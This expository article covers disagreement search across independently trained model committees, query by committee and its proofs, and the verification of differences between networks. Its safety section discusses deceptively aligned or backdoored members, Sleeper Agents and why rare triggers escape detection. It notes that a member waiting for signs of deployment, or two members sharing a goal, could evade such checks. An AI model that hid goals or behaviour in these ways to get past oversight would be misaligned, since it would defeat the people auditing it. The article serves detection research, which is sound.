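# Searching for inputs on which independently trained models disagree

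## What a disagreement search is and what it is meant to find

A disagreement search is a procedure for finding inputs on which several models, trained separately for the same task, give different outputs. Together the models form a *committee*, and each model is a *member*. Machine-learning researchers first used the idea in query by committee, a method for deciding which examples a person should label. Researchers later used it in tools such as DeepXplore to find faults in neural networks. Work on AI safety raises the harder question of whether such a search could expose one member that pursues a hidden goal while behaving like the rest on every ordinary test.

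Models that score alike on one test can differ widely on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual development set. They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to test understanding of syntax. Some pairs swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

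*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper documents this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that yield different predictions outside the training distribution. It arises because training penalises errors only on the training distribution. Two models may therefore rely on different features that work equally well there, and one of those features may lead to wrong predictions elsewhere.

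Sometimes a single run behaves differently from the others. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports five runs of each of several image models on a task of telling same from different. In one of the two best configurations, one run did much worse than the others on all three unfamiliar test sets, and in the other configuration, two runs did. The five runs in each configuration started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the training examples were batched.

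In these cases the researchers already had a test that revealed the difference. Random sampling is a poor way to find a difference that nobody has foreseen. If two models differ on a fraction r of ordinary inputs, the probability that n random inputs reveal no difference is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is one in a million, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of finding no difference, and it takes about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

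A disagreement search improves on these odds in one of two ways. *Pool selection* scores a fixed collection of existing inputs and keeps those on which the members differ most. *Input synthesis* constructs new inputs by following gradients, mutating old inputs or running a generative model. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) made much the same distinction between constructing queries and filtering them from a stream of random inputs. They had a practical reason to filter, because Baum and Lang had earlier let a learning algorithm construct images of handwritten characters for labelling, and many of the images contained no recognisable character. Pool selection avoids this problem but can only return inputs already in the pool. Synthesis can produce inputs outside the pool, but some may have no right answer, and a difference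 between members on those inputs means little.

### Scoring disagreement

Both kinds of search need a *disagreement score*, a number for how far the members' outputs on one input differ. Take a committee of C members, and let p_m(y) be the probability that member m gives to answer y on the input in question. Let V(y) be the number of members whose most probable answer is y. Vote entropy uses the votes alone:

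Vote entropy = − Σ_y (V(y)/C) · log₂(V(y)/C)

It is zero when the vote is unanimous and highest when the votes spread evenly over the answers. A second score also takes account of how confident the members are. Write q(y) for the committee average, the mean of p_m(y) over all members. The score is the mean Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between each member and that average:

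Mean KL = (1/C) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) · log₂( p_m(y) / q(y) )

Ko (2016), in *Active Learning*, credits the first score to Dagan and Engelson in 1995 and the second to McCallum and Nigam in 1998.

Splitting the logarithm in the second formula gives an equivalent form, in which H stands for entropy:

Mean KL = H(q) − (1/C) Σ_m H(p_m)

The first term is the uncertainty about the output of a randomly drawn member when its identity is unknown. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the member is known. Their difference is the mutual information between the output and the choice of member, which measures how much an observer can learn from the output about which member produced it. An input therefore scores zero when every member is uncertain between two answers and all assign them the same probabilities. When all members answer with certainty, the second term is zero and mean KL equals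 vote entropy. Freund and colleagues reach a parallel result for noiseless rules with two possible labels, where the information expected from a label is the entropy of the split between the rules that predict 0 and those that predict 1.

Neither score singles out a lone dissenter. In a committee of ten confident members, a 5–5 split scores 1 bit on both measures and a 9–1 split only 0.47. A search for one deviant member needs an *odd-one-out score*, which is high only when one member departs while the others agree. Such a score can take several forms. A simple one starts from the distance between two members, d(m, j) = ½ Σ_y |p_m(y) − p_j(y)|, and is defined for three members or more:

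Odd-one-out = the largest value, over all members m, of (distance from m to its nearest peer) − (widest distance between any two of the others)

Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question, and consider two inputs.

| Input | Probability of "yes" from each member | Vote entropy (bits) | Mean KL (bits) | Odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.55, 0.02 | 0.918 | 0.574 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.918 | 0.479 | 0.80 |

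The members vote two to one on both inputs, so vote entropy cannot separate them. Mean KL ranks A first because the members' predictions on A range from near-certain yes to near-certain no. The odd-one-out score ranks B first by a wide margin because two members give the same probability on B and the third differs by 0.80, while the three probabilities on A are spread out. Vote entropy can also exaggerate small disagreements. Probabilities of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.48 still produce a two-to-one vote and a vote entropy of 0.918 bits, although mean KL is only about 0.001.

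### What a comparison can and cannot establish

Comparing members is useful because nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. If a question has one right answer and two members answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Freund and colleagues analyse an algorithm in which the learner draws two rules consistent with all the labels so far, compares their predictions on a fresh unlabelled input, and asks a teacher for the label only if they differ. People then need to judge only a small number of inputs instead of the whole stream. Disagreement is weaker evidence of an error when a question has several acceptable answers, as most requests for free text do.

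Comparing models cannot reveal a mistake they all make. For example, a committee made up of the BERT copies that scored near zero on the swapped sentences in HANS would agree on almost all of those sentences and almost always be wrong.

A disagreement also does not show which model is at fault. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, makes a theoretical version of this point while studying how to tell a tampered function from the original. If an attacker can pick any two functions that agree on most inputs, and then choose an input on which they differ, nothing about the pair shows which function is the original, and a defender can generally do no better than guess. Telling them apart requires an outside assumption. One option is to side with the majority, which assumes that faults are rare and that models do not share them.

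Ordinary disagreement is also common. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that models of the same architecture, fine-tuned with different random seeds, give different predictions on about 8% of the items in MNLI, the dataset McCoy and colleagues used to train their copies. At that rate, two models would disagree on about 8,000 of 100,000 such items, even if neither model had any goal. A search that only ranks inputs by disagreement could hide a significant difference among thousands of borderline cases.

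### The safety question

A *goal-driven member* is a member whose outputs on some inputs serve to bring about an outcome rather than to answer correctly. A model trained only to answer questions has no obvious reason to become one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers how this could happen to its proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain data and answer queries without goals of its own. Such a system would still affect the world, because people act on its answers. If it maximised its long-run accuracy, it could gain by giving answers that make the world more predictable. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. When several answers would each come true once announced, the system could in effect choose among them without losing accuracy.

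Bengio and colleagues want the training objective to allow exactly one valid probability for each query, since several equally correct answers could let a hidden process steer events. They think such a process is unlikely to arise, though they say the threat needs more research. A theory of the data that also encodes an agenda takes longer to describe, and in their scheme ten extra bits of description cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Where the objective leaves the answer open, honest models in a committee can also disagree, so disagreement there would be poor evidence that a model has a goal.

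The later paper on the same design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), defines danger more exactly. It considers a specific harmful event and a guardrail that withholds any answer whose release would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it with the guardrail still raises those log-odds above a system-wide threshold. To get past the guardrail, it must underestimate harm. For the harms the paper considers, it must do so either by a very large amount or in a coordinated way across many queries. In the paper's example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot must wrongly pass 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would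 be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence.

The theorem itself bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at initialisation, in any group of predictors with about the same training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, assuming C_bad is finite. The argument depends mainly on both quantities being small, which the paper gives reasons for but does not prove. One reason is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

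Bengio and colleagues state this guarantee for a single predictor and leave deployments with several interacting predictors to future work. A committee whose members merely answer the same questions is a simpler case. If each independent run has a chance of at most b of being dangerous, then among C runs the chance of at least one dangerous member is at most C·b, and the chance of two or more is at most b²·C(C − 1)/2. For five members and b = 1%, those limits are 5% and 0.1%. So if the bound holds and is small, the case to worry about is a lone goal-driven member among honest ones, which is where an odd-one-out score works best. Two members with the same goal would defeat the score, because each would have a near neighbour. If training favours hidden goals, b is large and the calculation does not rule this out.

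Because the predictor must coordinate its errors, underestimating harm on many queries, a search has many chances to catch it, and one may be enough. But each underestimate can be small, which makes it harder to detect. If two members put the probability of harm at 3% and a third puts it at 0.5%, the odd-one-out score is only 0.025, well below what ordinary noise produces, even though the odds of harm differ by a factor of about six. A search for this kind of fault would work better if it measured distance in log-odds, the unit the guardrail uses.

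The 2026 paper comes closest to such a search in a remark on how its claims could be refuted. It suggests training many predictors independently, then using red-teaming or adversarial search to look for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it. This procedure would test predictors for danger without comparing their outputs on the same input. The 2025 paper uses a criterion much like mean KL, but for choosing experiments. The Scientist AI would favour experiments whose outcomes tell us most about which theory of the data is correct.

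### Backdoors as stand-ins for a hidden goal

To test whether a search works, experimenters need a committee in which they know which member is at fault and on which inputs. They can create one by planting the fault themselves. A *trigger* is an input, or a feature of an input, that switches on behaviour otherwise absent, and a *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model so that it appears only when the trigger is present. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model's output changes. It exploits a weakness left by ordinary training rather than a planted fault. A disagreement search can find both triggers and adversarial examples, because members differ in their weaknesses as well as in their planted behaviour.

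Backdoors are connected to hidden goals by *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model performs well in training because it has reasoned that doing so will let it act otherwise later. Hilton (2024) observed in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on ARC's work, that current training methods optimise average performance on familiar inputs and give no good guarantee about the worst case. A deceptively aligned model would match a well-behaved one on typical training inputs but differ sharply on inputs containing clues that training is over. ARC therefore treats it as a special kind of backdoored model, with the well-behaved model as the unmodified original and the clues as the trigger.

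Experimenters have built such stand-ins in language models. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, describes research that deliberately creates misaligned models to study how the misalignment arises and whether anything removes it. One example is *Sleeper Agents*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic in which models were given backdoors that were hard to remove with standard safety training. In an online discussion, one of its authors argued that these were more than ordinary backdoored models because they reasoned in ways consistent with deceptive alignment. A commenter objected that the result shows a backdoor can persist once present, but not how likely one is to arise unless someone maliciously plants it. These points can both be true, but the objection matters less for testing search methods, because such a test only needs to show whether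 the search would find the behaviour if it were there.

The analogy between planted backdoors and hidden goals fails in ways that matter more directly for committees. An experimenter who plants a backdoor in one member knows the others are clean, but in ordinary training, whatever produced a hidden goal in one run may produce it in the next. ARC runs into this problem with its own theoretical defence. The defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect model's outputs and raises an alarm if the suspect departs from their majority vote on an input. This works in ARC's formal game if the backdoored and clean functions differ rarely enough, because the trigger is random and the samples are likely to miss it. ARC doubts the defence would carry over to deceptive alignment, because the new models could also become deceptively aligned.

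The trigger differs as well. A planted trigger is often a fixed phrase or patch, which a search can find by identifying the right feature. A goal-driven member would respond to whatever it interpreted as a sign that it was out of training, which might be a long and consistent situation rather than a single phrase. For this reason, success with planted triggers probably overstates what a search would achieve against such a member. But it can also understate it, because a backdoor may change the output only on one exact string, whereas a predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues fear would usually have to misjudge harm repeatedly, leaving more for a search to find.

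## Proofs about querying where a committee disagrees

Unlabelled inputs are often cheap to collect, while the people who can label them are expensive. To reduce the labelling needed, *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed requesting a label only where a group of trained models disagrees. Under certain assumptions, the number of labels needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number that random labelling would need. The method does not reduce the number of inputs examined, which matters a great deal when disagreement is very rare.

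### The algorithm

The task is to answer yes or no, and the correct answers follow an unknown rule, the *target*, which belongs to a known class of rules. The *version space* is the set of rules in that class that agree with every label received so far. At the start it contains the whole class, and each label removes the rules that would have given the other answer. With a committee of two, the procedure runs as follows:

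1. Take the next unlabelled input from a random stream.
2. Draw two members at random from the version space and compare their answers.
3. If the answers match, discard the input and return to step 1.
4. If they differ, ask a teacher for the correct answer, remove every rule that contradicts it, and return to step 1.

Seung and colleagues give every rule the same initial weight. Freund and colleagues allow any known prior distribution over the rules and draw committee members in proportion to it. Their algorithm also stops once the members agree on enough inputs in a row, and then predicts with a rule drawn from those that remain.

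If an input divides the version space into a share F that answers yes and a share 1 − F that answers no, two models drawn independently from that space disagree with probability 2F(1 − F). The label provides H(F) of information on average, where H is the entropy of a two-way split. Both quantities peak at F = ½, so filtering by disagreement favours inputs that cut the version space nearly in half. It does so without computing the size of either part, which is impractical for most models. Seung and colleagues also consider committees of 2k members that query only inputs on which the vote splits k to k. As k grows, the share of the version space that each label removes approaches half, and the information it provides approaches one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

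Committee querying favors inputs that split the models evenly, whereas an odd-one-out score favors inputs on which one model disagrees with the rest. If only 1% of the version space disagrees with the rest on an input, two random members differ there about 2% of the time, and the label gives only 0.08 bits of information on average.

### The high-low game

The simplest worked case is a game of guessing a threshold between 0 and 1, where every position is equally likely. Each input is a random number in the same range, and its correct label is yes if it exceeds the threshold and no otherwise. After some inputs have been labeled, the threshold must lie between the largest number labeled no and the smallest labeled yes, an interval of length L.

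*Information, prediction, and query by committee*, which Freund, Seung and colleagues wrote before their longer 1997 paper, states the chance of a disagreement and the information in an accepted query. It omits the working, so the derivation here is a reconstruction.

A random input falls inside the interval with probability L. If it does, its position F, measured as a fraction of the way across, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A share F of the remaining thresholds lies below the input and answers yes. Averaging the chance of disagreement over all positions gives:

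P(two members disagree) = L · ∫₀¹ 2F(1 − F) dF = L/3

For the information in an accepted query, each position counts in proportion to its chance of causing a disagreement:

Mean gain = ∫₀¹ 2F(1 − F) H(F) dF ÷ ∫₀¹ 2F(1 − F) dF = 6 ∫₀¹ F(1 − F) H(F) dF

With natural logarithms, H(F) = −F ln F − (1 − F) ln(1 − F), and by symmetry its two terms contribute equally. Since the integral of Fᵏ ln F from 0 to 1 is −1/(k + 1)², the result is:

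Mean gain = 12 ∫₀¹ (F³ − F²) ln F dF = 12 · (1/9 − 1/16) = 7/12 nat

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 7/12 nat is about 0.84 bits. The expected gain from an accepted query does not depend on L, so it is the same for the hundredth query as for the first. The label of a random input gives no information unless the input falls inside the interval, where the average of H(F) is ½ nat, so its expected gain is L/2 nat. When L is 0.001, an accepted query yields on average more than a thousand times as much information as a random label.

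At 7/12 nat per query, the interval typically shrinks to about 56% of its length with each label. Narrowing the threshold to one part in a million takes about 24 labels. Always querying the exact midpoint would take 20, and labelling random inputs would take about two million.

The committee does not reduce the number of inputs that must be drawn, though. Finding a disagreement takes 3/L draws on average, or about three million when L is one in a million. Seung and colleagues noted as a practical drawback that the time needed to find a query grows as the inverse of the error. The committee also learns less per input drawn than a learner that labels everything, because two random members agree on two-thirds of the inputs that fall inside the interval, and those inputs go unlabeled. It gains 7L/36 nat per draw, about 39% of the L/2 gained by labeling everything.

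### The theorem of 1997

Freund and colleagues proved that the saving in labels extends well beyond this game. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The target belongs to the class, comes from a prior distribution that the learner knows, and produces labels without noise.
- The learner can draw members from the posterior distribution, which here means the prior restricted to the version space.
- The class has a finite VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination, and it is 1 for thresholds.
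- Whatever the earlier labels were, the next query has an expected gain of more than g bits, for some fixed g above zero.

Choose a tolerable error ε and a tolerable chance of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops, its final predictions are wrong with probability below ε, and it has drawn fewer than m₀ inputs and requested fewer than n₀ labels, where:

m₀ = max{ 4d/(eδ), [160(d + 1)/(gε)] · max[6, ln(80(d + 1)/(εδ²g))]² }

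n₀ = [10(d + 1)/g] · ln(4m₀/δ)

The error ε appears in n₀ only inside logarithms, while m₀ grows slightly faster than 1/ε. For the high-low game, with g = 0.84 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give these limits:

| Tolerable error | Limit on inputs drawn | Limit on labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 9.6 million | about 490 |
| 1 in a billion | about 390 trillion | about 900 |

The limits are loose, since by the direct calculation above, six labels typically bring the error in the high-low game down to 1 in 100. Even so, reducing the allowed error by a factor of ten million less than doubles the limit on labels but multiplies the limit on inputs by about 40 million.

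The proof compares the information in two sets of labels. If the teacher labelled all of the first m inputs, the total information would grow only as the logarithm of m, because later labels become predictable. Each query yields at least g bits on average, so the information from queries grows in proportion to their number. The queried inputs are among these m, so the number of queries can also grow only as the logarithm of m. The gaps between queries must therefore lengthen exponentially, which means that two random members agree on almost all inputs. Given the labels seen so far, the target is a random draw from the version space. Two members therefore disagree exactly as often as one member disagrees with the target, which is the expected error.

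Showing that a positive g exists is harder. Freund and colleagues found a lower limit of 0.672 bits, in any number of dimensions, for an idealised problem in which each input cuts a convex version space with a plane. They then extended the result to perceptrons, which answer yes when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. With uniform distributions, the limit for perceptrons is 0.672·α⁵ᵈ, where d here is the number of dimensions and α measures how tightly an initial round of random labels has confined the target around a known direction. This limit is tiny in high dimensions unless α is very close to 1. In an earlier paper, they argued that the 0.672 figure should also hold for neural networks with smooth units once the version space is small, because the network's output is then nearly linear in its weights.

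Several of the conditions are doubtful for real committees. In the earlier paper, Freund and colleagues said their main unrealistic assumption was a noiseless target inside the class. They partly address the problem of a mistaken prior. If the prior understates the probability of some rules by at most a factor λ, the limit on draws rises by a factor of about λ², while the limit on labels rises only by a term in log λ. For example, a prior that understates the probability of some rules by a factor of a thousand could multiply the limit on draws by about a million.

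Sampling committee members from the posterior is also difficult. In their simulations, Seung and colleagues first used ordinary perceptron training to find one consistent set of weights, then moved those weights randomly within the version space to get a fair sample. Researchers who train several networks from different random seeds usually skip the second step. Their networks may all come from the part of the version space that training reaches easily, in which case agreement between them no longer measures the error.

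### When labels are noisy

When labels are noisy, one wrong label can make step 4 permanently remove the right rule. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) analyses algorithms that remove a rule only once the labels show, with high confidence, that another rule does better. In their basic form, these algorithms request a label wherever any two surviving rules differ, rather than relying on two random members.

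Their cost depends on how widely those differences spread. Take a rule h and gather every rule in the class that differs from h on at most a fraction r of inputs. Let D(r) be the fraction of inputs on which at least two of the gathered rules disagree. The *disagreement coefficient* of h is:

θ = the largest value of D(r)/r over all r > 0

(strictly, the supremum). If θ is small, rules that are nearly right differ from one another only in a small region, and the algorithm can concentrate its labels there. For thresholds, θ is 2, because the rules within r of a threshold at z have thresholds between z − r and z + r. In the noiseless case, reaching error ε then takes at most roughly θ · d · log(1/ε) labels, up to further logarithmic factors.

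Hanneke's second example applies directly to triggers. Suppose each rule answers yes inside one interval and no everywhere else. For a target interval of length b − a, the coefficient θ is 1/(b − a) or 4, whichever is larger. When this interval is short, a rule that never answers yes is close to the target, and many rules with short intervals elsewhere are almost as close. Those intervals can lie anywhere, so on every input some of these rules disagree. If the yes region covers one input in a billion, θ is a billion, and the promised saving disappears.

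When the best rule in the class has an error rate ν above zero, the guarantees weaken further. In Hanneke's bounds, the excess error over the best rule falls roughly as ν·√(θd/n) after n labels, the same square-root decline that random labelling gives. No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, since for most classes some distribution forces an excess error of order ν/√n. If ν is 1%, reaching an excess error of one in a billion would then take something like 10¹⁴ labels. Hanneke proves faster rates for milder noise, where every rule with nearly the lowest error also gives nearly the same answers as the best one.

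The noise also keeps generating label requests. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) explains that an algorithm processing n inputs must, in the worst case, request labels in proportion to ν·n. If ν is 1%, a stream of three billion inputs could produce about 30 million requests, nearly all about ordinary noise.

Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* later removed one of these obstacles by giving an algorithm whose leading term in the number of labels does not contain θ. For every class, that term is below the number of labels needed with random labelling by a factor proportional to ν. At a ν of 1%, the saving is on the order of a hundredfold, but the 10¹⁴ above stays at the same order of magnitude.

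### A trigger of one in a billion

Suppose one member of a fixed committee answers like the others except on a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs. The labels collected so far almost certainly don't cover the trigger, so they don't exclude this member's rule from the version space. Comparing the members on a random stream of inputs will reveal the difference only when the trigger appears. For a trigger of frequency r, it takes about 3/r inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, or about three billion in this case.

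Query by committee as Seung and colleagues defined it would take longer still, because it draws new members for every input. If 1% of the version space shares the triggered behaviour, two random members disagree on only about one trigger in fifty, and the 95% figure rises to about 150 billion inputs. A fixed committee that already contains the deviant member avoids this delay.

A trigger may appear in even fewer than one in a billion inputs. If each word of a text were drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, a particular five-word phrase would appear at a given position with probability 10⁻²⁰. Real text is not random in this way, but someone who plants a trigger can choose a phrase that nobody would write by accident. A goal-driven member that waits for signs of real use could be even harder to catch, because the test inputs may contain no such signs, in which case no number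 of draws would be enough. Filtering a stream is a reasonable way to find broader triggers. If a member departs from the others on one request in 10,000, about 30,000 comparisons suffice.

The theorem gives little help with the rare cases because it bounds average error. A trigger of one in a billion can change a member's error rate by at most one in a billion. A guarantee that the error is below 1% therefore holds just as well for a member with the triggered behaviour as for one without it. Setting ε below one in a billion removes that gap on paper, but the algorithm's stopping rule then becomes very expensive. After n labels it requires this many consecutive agreements:

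tₙ = (1/ε) · ln(π²(n + 1)²/(3δ))

With ε at one in a billion, δ at 5% and 30 labels so far, that is about 11 billion consecutive inputs without a disagreement.

The condition on information gain also fails for triggers. If there are N possible inputs and N equally likely rules, each of which departs from honest answers on exactly one input, then every input splits the version space into shares of 1/N and 1 − 1/N. For N of one billion, the expected gain from the first query is about 0.00000003 bits. The theorem still applies with a g that small, but its limit on labels is then tens of billions, more than the one billion needed to label every input. The high-low game allowed an exponential saving because each answer ruled out a range of thresholds, whereas an honest answer here rules out only one trigger.

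The theory also assumes that inputs are very easy to obtain and labels are hard to obtain. In a safety search, a program that compares models needs no labels to detect a disagreement, but it must run every member on every input, so the main burden is the number of inputs drawn. Query by committee reduces the number of labels needed but does not make a rare disagreement appear sooner.

### Constructing the queries

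A learner that can construct its inputs can query the midpoint in the high-low game immediately, instead of waiting for a useful input to arrive in the stream. Seung and colleagues suggested that constructing queries might be better when finding one takes too long, and cited work by Kinzel and Ruján on perceptrons. Their method builds inputs at right angles to the current weight vector, on the boundary between yes and no. With moderate numbers of examples, its predictions were only slightly worse than the committee's, and it found queries much faster.

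How much constructing queries helps depends on the class of rules. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare two classes that look equally hard at first. In one, n points lie on a convex curve in the plane, and each rule is a straight line that separates yes from no. For each point, some line separates it from all the others, so a learner that may query only those points has to try about n of them in the worst case. A learner that may query anywhere in the plane can narrow down the line by a kind of binary search, because the answer at a point off the curve also constrains where the line runs.

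Their other class is the intervals again, and constructing queries does not help there. If the yes region can be a single point among n, every learner needs about n queries in the worst case, because a no at one point rules out only that point. A backdoor that affects the model's output on only one exact string is of this kind. Constructed queries could find a backdoor faster if inputs resembling the trigger also shifted the output a little, because a search could then follow the shift. The proofs do not establish which case describes real models.

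Wang and Dughmi also explain the *star number*, which separates easy from hard classes when a learner can only choose inputs from a pool. It is the size of the largest set of inputs in which each input has an alternative rule that differs from a shared baseline rule on that input and no other in the set. The number of labels needed grows as log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least as fast as 1/ε if it is infinite. When the baseline rule always answers honestly and there is one alternative for every possible trigger, the star number is as large as the number of possible triggers.

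*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) studies linear rules in d dimensions that give one of the two answers on only a small fraction p of inputs. A learner that chooses inputs from a pool needs roughly d/p labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, unless the pool is exponentially large in d. In high dimensions random inputs lie almost at right angles to one another, so finding one example of the rare answer helps little in finding the next. A learner that constructs its own inputs needs about 1/p labels plus a term close to d. Constructing inputs therefore saves most of the labels needed after the first rare example, but finding that example still takes about 1/p labels.

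Without noise, a learner could avoid needing even that many queries by querying points extremely far from the origin, where the rare answer is easy to find. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a tiny amount of noise makes this strategy fail, because almost no natural inputs lie that far out and the noise can make every answer there uninformative. They also find that the 1/p term disappears if the learner starts with a few random examples of the rare answer. By analogy, investigators who already had several triggered outputs, perhaps from an incident, might map the rest of a backdoor with a modest number of queries.

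A learner that constructs its own queries can also miss the inputs that matter. Freund and colleagues show this with a version of the high-low game that has two thresholds, one for each of two kinds of question. A learner that asks about only one kind can gain a full bit of information from every query and still never reduce its errors on the other kind. Filtering a stream prevents this, because both kinds keep arriving in their natural proportions. A program that constructs inputs to maximise a disagreement score could likewise keep returning variants of one difference between the committee members.

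The oldest objection to constructed queries is that people may be unable to answer them. The standard example is Baum and Lang's handwritten characters, many of which were unrecognisable, and Wang and Dughmi report that researchers have often viewed the approach as impractical for this reason. In a disagreement search, the problem arises one step later. The program can find without help that two committee members disagree on a meaningless image, but a person must then decide which member is wrong, and it may be that neither is.

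## Proofs about how hard the rarest disagreements are to find

A program with access to the weights of two networks can calculate where their outputs differ instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up in a stream of inputs. For small networks and small regions of input, it can find an input on which they differ or prove that none exists. Complexity theory suggests that no method can do this quickly for every pair of networks. A stronger result from cryptography is that an attacker can build two networks that differ on a great many inputs without anyone else being able to find even one in a feasible time.

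### Exhaustive search

Trying every input is hopeless even for a small image classifier, because there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Networks built from ReLU units, as many are, allow a shortcut. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once a search fixes which units are on, meaning that they pass on their input, each network is a linear function, and standard linear programming quickly finds the largest difference between the two networks' outputs for that pattern. The search can then go through on-off patterns instead of inputs. Two networks with 200 units each have up to 2⁴⁰⁰ joint patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, although many of them never occur.

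A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time polynomial in the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it efficiently. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether two ReLU networks differ by at least ε on some input in a given region. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved the same for deciding whether the networks give different top classes for some input. They also repaired a flaw in the earlier proof, which had used the differing input as the solution to check. The repaired proof instead uses the on-off pattern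 of the networks' ReLUs, from which linear programming can find a differing input.

Both proofs start from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which is to find an input to a single network N that satisfies a list of linear constraints on its input and output. This problem is hard because ReLU units can compute logic. For truth values of 0 and 1, for example, "a or b or c" equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). The 2021 proof turns the problem into a comparison of two networks as follows:

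1. Take N itself as the first network.
2. Add units to a copy of N that compute v, the amount by which the worst-broken constraint is broken. If every constraint holds, v is zero or negative.
3. Let the second network output N(x) plus a bonus of max(0, min(2ε, ε − v)).

The bonus reaches ε exactly when v is zero or less, so the two networks differ by at least ε on the solutions and nowhere else. A fast method for finding such differences would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. In the version about disagreements over the top class, the first network outputs N(x) + 1 and N(x) − 1, so its first class always scores higher. The second network outputs v and −v, so its second class scores higher only when v is negative. This version needs strict constraints, and the 2024 paper first proves that the problem with strict constraints is also NP-complete.

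If the constraints have a single solution, the pair behaves much like an honest model and a copy with one trigger. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The reduction uses networks designed to encode the constraints, so it does not show that networks trained on data are equally hard to compare.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Verification tools avoid checking most of the on-off patterns one by one by calculating with ranges. They start with a box of inputs and compute, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can reach. To compare two networks, a tool could analyze each one separately and subtract the results, but the errors add up. Suppose a unit receives a value between −10 and 10 in both networks, and the two values never differ by more than 0.1. The usual linear approximation of a ReLU unit over that range has an error of up to 2.5 in either direction. Subtracting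 two such approximations leaves a possible difference of about 5, although the true difference is at most 0.1.

*Differential verification* carries a separate bound on the difference itself. For a layer with weights W₁ and biases b₁ in one network and W₂ and b₂ in the other, receiving x and y, the new difference is:

(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂)

The difference from the previous layer is multiplied by W₁, and the layer adds a term that depends on how much the two networks' weights and biases differ. A ReLU unit never enlarges a difference, so in the example the bound stays at 0.1. If the final bound is too loose, the tool cuts the input box in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

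VeryDiff, the tool from the 2024 paper, applies this method to networks of modest size:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Input regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | layers of 50 units | boxes from earlier verification work |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | from 2 layers of 100 to 3 of 1,024 | every pixel within 3 to 6 units of a reference image, or 15 to 24 pixels free and the rest fixed |
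| Particle jets at CERN | 16 | 2 layers of 20 to 80, or 4 of 20 | 0.1 to 3 standard deviations |
| Types of rice | 7 | 2 layers of 20 to 80, or 4 of 40 | 0.5 to 3 standard deviations |

With a limit of two minutes per question, VeryDiff settled 303 of 306 questions about numerical differences between the collision-avoidance networks, 150 with a proof and 153 by finding an input on which the networks differed. On the smallest digit network, it settled 414 of 701. The digit-network questions cover only tiny regions of the space of possible images, and the check would miss a trigger outside those regions.

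The benchmarks also compare each network with a pruned copy of itself, in some cases after further training, whereas a committee's members come from separate training runs. Separate runs can leave a layer's units in any order, so corresponding entries in the two weight matrices usually differ a lot. Teuber and colleagues found that their method's advantage shrinks as the weight differences grow and when the networks have four hidden layers instead of two. An older tool, ReluDiff, did well in the 2021 tests when the weights differed by about 0.00009 on average. At an average difference of 0.48, it was slower than the new tool and timed out on the tighter tolerances.

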